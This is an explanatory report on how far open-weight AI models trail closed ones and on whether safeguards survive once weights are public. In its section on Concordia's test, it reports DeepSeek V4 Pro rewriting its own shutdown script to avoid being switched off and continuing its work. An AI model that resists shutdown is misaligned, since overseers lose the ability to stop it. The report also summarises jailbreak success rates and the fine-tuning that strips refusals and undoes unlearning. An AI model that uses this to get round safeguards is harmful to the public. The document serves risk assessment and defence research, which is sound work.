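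Epoch AI used a lenient rule to decide when an open-weight model had caught up with a closed one. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the gap rose to six months.

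Kimi K2.6 shows how the strict and lenient rules differ. It scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By the strict rule, it was at least five months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro had already scored higher. But the plausible range for K2.6's score ran from 148 to 159, so the lenient rule could count it as level with newer models.

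The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the best models had gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so the estimate that open-weight models are four months behind closed ones is probably too low.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train for public tests because they already know the questions or style. Those who make open-weight models probably train more heavily for the well-known tests, or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. Epoch AI says its own average may be too low for the same reason.

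Some of the difference may come from how people run private tests. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of sending the questions to the developers. If a host sets the model up badly, the score drops. OpenAI has also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could make closed models look better than they are.

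Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task few developers are likely to have practised for. Open-weight models trailed closed models by about seven months. This is only one test with 60 photographs, but the result fits the pattern.

Different tests can disagree about which of two models is better. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on a selection of tests for AI agents. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 had only reached the level of closed models from April, before Fable 5 came out. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They attribute this partly to the tools Anthropic has built around it and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

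### The gap in cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of how well models can attack computer systems. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Its December 2026 follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, found that the gap had "broadly held".

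| Open-weight model | Type of test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM 5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM 5.2 (June 2026) | Long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Three newer simulated attacks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

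AISI has fewer results from long attacks, so it is less confident in them. It is also hard to tell whether a model that gets stuck halfway lacks the necessary skill or has lost track of its plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Other estimates are similar or a little higher. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM 5.3 with earlier closed models using Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM 5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Its summary of the model's cyber abilities did not give the gap in months.

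Measuring the gap in months also leaves out price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $0.28 at the developer's advertised price. The money for one attempt with the closed model would therefore pay for about 45 attempts with the open-weight one.

### Stronger models that outsiders cannot use

All these comparisons measure the lag from when a closed model becomes available for testing, but its developer may have had it for months. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Measured from mid-February, Ergo's lag on 3 December would have been 291 days instead of 177.

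That comparison is a little unfair to Ergo, because Amazon must also have had its model for some time before publishing it. A fair measure would compare when both developers finished training, but they rarely disclose those dates. Closed labs seem to wait longer to release their models, partly because they spend more time on safety tests. They also keep some of their best models private, so the gap between what the leading labs have and what anyone can download is probably larger than the published estimates.

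### Why a tenth of the compute does not mean years of delay

Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on ECI less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but the difference is too large to be only estimation error.

Suppose that better methods and more chips together improve the best models each year by as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. A lab with the same methods as the leader but a tenth of the compute would then be one year behind. If it is only four to six months behind, it must be making up a factor of about three to five in compute some other way. Distillation could account for most of that, since Epoch AI estimates that it reduces the compute needed several-fold.

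But if the true gap is 8 to 10 months, as private tests suggest, the factor is only about 1.5 to 2. In that case, public tests make the followers look closer than they are, and their efficiency is less surprising.

DeepSeek and other labs with little compute also have good reason to look for methods that need less of it. They have found some, though the leading labs can copy them. Epoch AI thinks the gap has stayed fairly steady mainly because the difference in compute has also stayed fairly steady.

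### Is the gap growing?

Cloutier and colleagues think that open-weight models are catching up faster. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They found that this time roughly halved from one era to the next, falling from 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models to 4.8 months in the era of agents. But the trend rests on only three eras, and the last figure rises to six months if the agent era starts with GPT-5.2 instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

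Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is similarly optimistic. It uses data from the research group METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, estimates that open-weight models trail by 4.4 months. It also estimates that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. These figures imply that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long and that open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Extending the trend that far is risky, because a lab that learns from the leaders will find it harder to keep up its pace once no one is ahead of it.

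In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that an open-weight model would be at the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days that day.

Other evidence suggests that the gap has widened. On the 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both public and private tests. Epoch AI's average also rose, though only from three months to four. The gap shrinks when a good open-weight model comes out and widens again with the next closed one. Mozilla reported a difference of only 5 ECI points on 1 September. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend.

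Together, these figures show no clear trend in the gap as measured in months. But if closed models are improving faster than before, the same number of months means a larger difference in ability. At 14 ECI points a year, a four-month gap is just under 5 points. At twice that rate, it would be more than 9.

Several things could make the gap grow. American companies are building data centres with millions of GPUs each, while export controls limit what Chinese labs can buy. Tang Jie, Z.AI's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Closed labs can also use their best models to speed up their own research before anyone else has access to them. In Interconnects, Lambert adds that closed labs may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their many users. He was surprised that their larger compute budgets had not increased their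 lead by mid-2026.

Chinese labs can still rent computing power abroad, and some may obtain smuggled chips. The gap also depends on which labs publish their weights. If Moonshot stopped releasing its best weights, open-weight models would fall further behind even if Chinese AI kept improving at the same rate.

### How much time does the gap give others to prepare?

For safety, the gap is roughly the time between a closed model gaining a dangerous ability and anyone being able to download a model with that ability. AISI calls this "preparation time". Anthropic used it in April 2026 to give Mythos Preview to selected security teams, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) says that GLM 5.3 had a similar ability to build complete attacks on its own, and puts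 the interval at five months. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM 5.3 on 21 August, so defenders may have had closer to four months.

The average gap is a poor guide to how long defenders have to prepare, because a single open-weight model that arrives early is enough to end their head start. Defenders also need to know that the ability exists, so the months a developer spends testing a model in private help only the people it tells.

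Large open-weight models take expensive hardware to run, but this limits access only for a short time. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that run on one consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less. A closed model's new ability may therefore reach companies and well-funded criminals within about half a year, and people with a good home computer within a year. That is enough time to fix many known software flaws, but probably not to replace old systems that nobody updates.

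## Can safeguards stay in a model after its weights are public?

Developers can make the safeguards in a model's weights more resistant to further training, but nobody has made them permanent. The most durable defence so far is to keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data, but by one estimate, undoing this in a model with 7 billion parameters would cost less than $100 in computing.

### What the developer gives up

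A closed model's filters, monitoring and account bans are part of the service that runs the model and are not contained in its weights. A developer of open weights can publish filters separately for companies to install if they want them. But anyone who has the model can easily switch these filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

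Without monitoring, the developer can't tell when criminals use its model to write fraudulent emails. Tse and colleagues add that a provider can mark its service's output as AI-generated, but someone who runs the weights privately can omit the mark.

The other big loss when weights are public is the ability to recall a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

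### Concordia's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

A test from November 2026 gives some idea of how much a provider's own safeguards contribute. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that wrote the open-weight risk framework with Z.AI, tested the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with and without guardrails, which are safeguards added around the model. DeepSeek paid Concordia a fee agreed in advance and could not change the findings.

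*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek V4 Pro worked in an environment with a script that would switch it off once it finished its task. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. In one case, the altered script printed "shutdown suppressed" and the model kept working.

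These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. In 80% of the runs without guardrails, the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, which could have changed its behaviour in either direction. Concordia itself urges caution about the result.

The results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, are more relevant to misuse. When Concordia's testers adapted their prompts to the model's replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

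Concordia found the August version much safer than the one DeepSeek had released in April. But it warned that the improvement depends on safeguards that skilled attackers can get around, according to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026). Concordia worked through DeepSeek's online service, so it tested the weights as DeepSeek had trained them, and its results don't cover what a user could do by changing them. DeepSeek has since adopted a policy of retesting its models without server-side filters before publishing the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

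### Refusals and knowledge

V4 Pro refuses some harmful requests even without guardrails, because it learned to in post-training. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove such refusals by training it further. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models less safe. A company that adapts an open-weight model to answer insurance questions could therefore make it refuse fewer dangerous requests, and the company would not know unless it repeated the safety tests.

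A model that refuses to explain something still contains the knowledge needed to explain it. Several newer defences try to make the model harder to retrain, but many of them also leave that knowledge in place. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that current safeguards of this type make a model safer at first but don't remove the harmful knowledge it gained in pretraining. A developer who wants more protection has to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material or find a way to erase it.

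### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of the first approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. To avoid handling dangerous information, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics, such as laboratory techniques with both good and bad uses.

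Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. If a document contained fewer than two of the words, it stayed in the training data. This cleared more than 90% of documents at almost no cost.
2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain unwanted material. Those above a threshold were dropped.

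The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every pretraining document that the word search had flagged. These made up 8.4% of the documents, and many were harmless. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. To see how long the effect of filtering would last, they trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers apply after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps and often much sooner.

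That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one such training run would take close to 10 GPU-hours and cost about $50. If the number of tokens stayed the same, a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would need 15 times as much computation, which would still cost under $1,000.

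The price of computing is therefore not much of an obstacle. But Maiwald and colleagues' figure assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text, which may be hard to find, and knows how to fine-tune a language model. For the largest models, the attacker would also need a GPU cluster and people who can run it, so Tse and colleagues expect malicious use of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Filtering does more to stop someone who only downloads a model and asks it questions than someone who can fine-tune it.

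Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, also tested filtering in protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot's model learns from text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already filter their training data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

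The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering had more effect on the larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Nearly all the clear damage was to predictions for one family, the retroviruses, and the filter made hardly any difference for some other families.

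Further training on the missing kind of data restored the lost ability in models of every size. The cost rose with model size, but even the most expensive case cost only $47 to $79. The retrained models also became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, though not by enough to deter anyone from retraining them.

### Which dangers can a developer filter out?

Filtering suits knowledge that is specialised, that a model can't easily infer and that most users never need. Advanced virology fits this description fairly well. A model trained on little of it can still write software, translate contracts and teach school biology. But some people need this knowledge, and removing it would make the model less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to terrorists.

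Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering training data is more durable when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrower scientific topics, perhaps because a model can fill a small gap from what it knows of neighbouring subjects. It also does little to prevent simple tendencies, such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests, presumably because a model can pick these up from a few examples but needs a lot of text to learn a field. In OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, one form of filtering was ineffective even against technical knowledge, so the details of the filter may matter a great deal.

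Cyberattack skills are much harder to filter out. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the code does, notice where it could go wrong and test the idea, and it fixes bugs the same way. A filter could remove ready-made attack programs and guides to criminal hacking. But a model that is good at long programming tasks could probably work out much of what they contain, and removing everything it might learn from would ruin it as a programming assistant. Defenders also need to find flaws, as the security teams with access to Mythos Preview showed. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

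Filtering has another weakness, whatever the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. This matters more now than in 2025 because people increasingly use models as agents that look things up and read long documents. Filtering still helps against a user who doesn't know what to look for, because a model that never learned the subject is also worse at suggesting where to start.

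Mistakes in filtering training data are expensive to correct, because a developer may discover them only after a long training run and may then have to start again. For example, a filter based on a list of English words will miss documents in other languages, and a strict filter will remove useful text. Filtering also cannot change a model that has already been trained, so a company that builds on someone else's base model depends on the original developer's choices.

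### Removing knowledge after training

A developer can try to erase knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. This is much cheaper than training a new model on filtered data. One method, circuit breaking, works on the activations computed in each layer. The developer trains a small set of additional weights to keep the activations unchanged on harmless text, but to turn them at right angles to their original direction on text about the unwanted subject.

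Two activations are at right angles when the products of their matching numbers add up to zero. For example, if the original activation is (3, 4), the new one could be (−4, 3), because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. Later layers were trained to use activations in the original direction, so they can't process the new one correctly. Another common method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random direction instead.

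Both methods seem to leave the knowledge in the weights in some form, since a little further training brings it back even when the model had appeared to lack it entirely. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as circuit breaking did.

Circuit breaking partly made up for filtering's main weakness by making the model worse at using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend using the two together. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

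Developers can also plan for the removal before training starts. They train the model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a small, known part of the weights, then delete that part before publication. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this produces two models for little more than the cost of one. The developer could publish the reduced version and keep the complete one for trusted users, such as vaccine laboratories.

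### Training for tamper resistance

Some methods prepare a model for attacks on its weights. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's activations to bring out unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining this with circuit breaking worked about as well overall as circuit breaking alone, though the combination was better against some hostile prompts.

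In a more ambitious method, TAR, the developer imitates retraining attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make the attacks less effective. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate. They cite two earlier studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

The most promising result of 2026 came from intervening earlier, during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the correct next token less probable. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers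 each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse the models were at answering medical and biology questions correctly than a model trained on everything. A higher number means a larger loss.

| Defence | Medicine | Biology | Tokens needed to undo it |
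|---|---|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Removing individual medical words and phrases | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU produced the model that knew least about medicine, but undoing it took only 1.5 times as much training as undoing filtering alone. A test of what a model knows at release can therefore be misleading about how safe it will remain. Suppression during pretraining took 20 times as much training to undo as filtering alone, and it did about half as much damage to the model's knowledge of biology as RMU. It also made the model slightly worse at answering general questions.

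Suppression's advantage over filtering grew with model size. It was 3 times as resistant as filtering in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters, and 20 times as resistant in the largest. If that trend continued, suppression could become a serious obstacle in a frontier model. But the trend is based on four small models, and Glarou and Jaggi used a milder setting for the largest.

In absolute terms, the protection is still weak. The 2.09 million tokens needed to undo the suppression are about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion on which the largest model had trained. Training on them takes 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the usual rule, which a single H100 could perform in under a minute at the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3.1.

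But predicting medical papers is easier than answering medical questions, so a model that passes this test may not have recovered everything. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the training to 0.08% of the original amount, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, but no worse than the model trained on data with individual words and phrases removed.

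This difference in measurement probably also helps explain why training on 100,000 tokens was enough to defeat filtering here, while filtering withstood hundreds of millions in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested answers to specialised questions in a larger model. Figures for tamper resistance are therefore useful mainly for comparing defences within the same study. They are harder to apply to the models that governments worry about, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, because the largest language model in either study had only 6.9 billion.

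## How much harm do public weights add?

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the increase in risk compared with not releasing them. Removing the model's safeguards helps an attacker only if the model can then do something that other tools could not. A fraudster, for example, can already write a convincing email, copy one from the internet or get a closed model to write one.

This became the usual way to argue about open weights after Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set it out in detail. They were developing an idea from a policy brief that some of them had written earlier, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). In its simplest form,

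added harm = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

If 10,000 people attempt a fraud, the model raises their success rate from 2% to 3%, and each success costs a victim $5,000, the added harm is $500,000. More people may also attempt the fraud because it is easier.

The chance of success without the model depends on what else the attacker could use. There are three common comparisons.

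| Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tools, such as web search and existing hacking software | The effect of having AI models at all |
| Closed services | The effect of making weights public |
| Open-weight models that are already available | The effect of one more release |

Two people can disagree about a model's marginal risk only because they compare it with different things. The same model can add a great deal of risk compared with a search engine and almost none compared with last month's open-weight release.

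The comparison with closed services also depends on how well their safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get round GLM 5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. But Anthropic chose the techniques and competes with Z.AI, which develops GLM 5.3. Three months earlier, the US government had also thought that users could get round the safeguards on Fable.

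Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing a risk: naming the threat and the likely attackers, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, giving evidence of any risk that open models add, considering how easily people could defend against that added risk, and stating the assumptions. They checked seven studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete by this standard. On their own, those six studies could not show that open models had increased the risk, though their conclusions may still be right.

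They then applied the method to two threats. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

### Can many small risks add up to a large one?

Suppose a developer may publish a model as long as it raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 10% over the best open-weight model already available. Twelve releases in a row could each pass this test and together more than triple the attacker's chance (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), without anyone having decided to accept an increase that large.

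OpenAI's own paper on the risks of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), raises this problem. It advises developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases that each add a little risk doesn't gradually reach a dangerous level.

Evaluators could keep the baseline from moving by comparing every new model with the tools available on one fixed date, or by setting a limit that stays the same whatever competitors publish. They would first have to agree on the baseline, and Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that this is often difficult.

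People who prefer the moving baseline can reply that withholding a model protects nobody if thousands of people already have an equally capable one. This is a good argument about a single developer's release but a poor one about all developers' releases together, because the baseline only moves when one of them publishes something slightly better. It therefore makes sense for a developer to ask how much harm its own release adds and for a government to look at the harm added by all of them.

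Defences can improve between releases too. Twelve small steps over three years leave more time to respond than one large step, and the benefits of open models also accumulate. This reply is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, because a software company can fix a flaw in days or weeks, whereas developing a vaccine and producing enough of it usually takes much longer.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

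Developers used to test the safety of open-weight models mainly by counting how often the models refused dangerous requests. But an attacker can remove the refusals, so before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars for GPU time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

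They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. For biology, they also trained it to research questions on the web and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards.

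On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on most of the tests another open-weight model scored nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, so gpt-oss probably added less capability than the comparison suggests.

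The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated attacks on a network, mostly because they used their time and tools badly or stopped too soon.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help beginners create known biological threats. OpenAI was already treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. The comparison with o3 therefore shows that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's limit, but not how far it trailed the most capable closed system.

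The test was much more demanding than counting refusals, but an attacker might get better results than Wallace and colleagues did. They had fairly little specialist training data, used simple software around the model and did not restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Most of their questions were harmless substitutes for the steps of an attack, and a model that answers them well may be of little use to someone working in a laboratory.

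### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models were closed, but they resembled open-weight models in that they ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

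The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks resembled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Completed all three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
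|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76 people) | 5.2% (4 of 77 people) |

The difference of one person is not statistically significant. The tasks turned out to be so hard that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

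Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably didn't make beginners several times as likely to succeed, but a moderate benefit remains possible.

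Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Someone learning to keep cells free of contamination may get more from watching an expert than from reading instructions.

The trial can't show what a trained biologist could do with the same models. A specialist knows what to ask and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials secretly or combine the tasks into one project, so even the few who succeeded did not face some of the hardest parts of a real attack.

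### Have stronger models changed the picture in biology?

The trial ended in August 2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that researchers at SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding participants back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Repeating the trial with these models might therefore produce a different result, though participants would still need to carry out the advice by hand.

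AI was already a great help with work done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a beginner in charge, which suggests that the beginners didn't get the most out of them.

More recent models still struggle to decide what to do next in a real laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 actual projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the necessary knowledge but often failed to apply it. An experienced biologist could supply such hints, so better models may at first help experts more than they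 help beginners.

Open-weight models have also improved since gpt-oss. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 had a higher general score than GPT-5, which the trial's participants had only for its last two weeks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. If an open-weight model reaches the same level in biology, it will not have the safeguards that run on a provider's servers.

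The 2025 results are therefore poor evidence about the open-weight models of December 2026. A convincing update would need a larger trial that included trained biologists and used current open-weight models with their refusals removed. Even that trial would measure only the change in the chance of success. The formula also requires the number of people who would attempt an attack and the harm it would do. For biological weapons, the number of people is very small and the harm could be enormous. A modest error in either could change the answer completely.

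### From Firefox's fixes to working attacks

In cybersecurity, researchers can test an attack on real software without harming anyone. Developers of open-source programs often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and attack people who still have the old version.

A team at Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3 could use public security fixes to attack the Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They gave the model only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, a user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer, including saved passwords.

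Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Preliminary tests and building a realistic environment for the model to work in brought the total to more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker starting from nothing would probably pay an amount between the two figures for a first success and much less for later ones.

The team spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome, but the model failed against it. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

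GLM 5.3 made a large difference here compared with ordinary tools, because such attacks used to take a lot of time and expertise. Anthropic had shown that Mythos could do similar work on Windows, but few people had access to it.

It is less clear how much of the risk comes from public weights. The team paid to use GLM 5.3 through online services, including Z.AI's own, and none of them refused or blocked the work. A closed service with equally weak safeguards would have been just as useful to an attacker. But a service could add better safeguards later, while people who have already downloaded GLM 5.3 can keep using it without them.

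Other tests suggest that the Firefox result wasn't a fluke. In September, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM 5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. A year earlier, gpt-oss failed all of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, though the two sets of tests are not directly comparable.

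### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders can use the same model to look for flaws. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.AI used GLM 5.3 to search 269 software projects and reported 2,436 vulnerabilities, 1,097 of them medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old. The Firefox experiment also helped defenders, because GLM 5.3's attacks on the latest versions relied on an unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release.

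But finding most of the flaws may not be enough, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its developers find and fix 90 of them. If an attacker then has a 10% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

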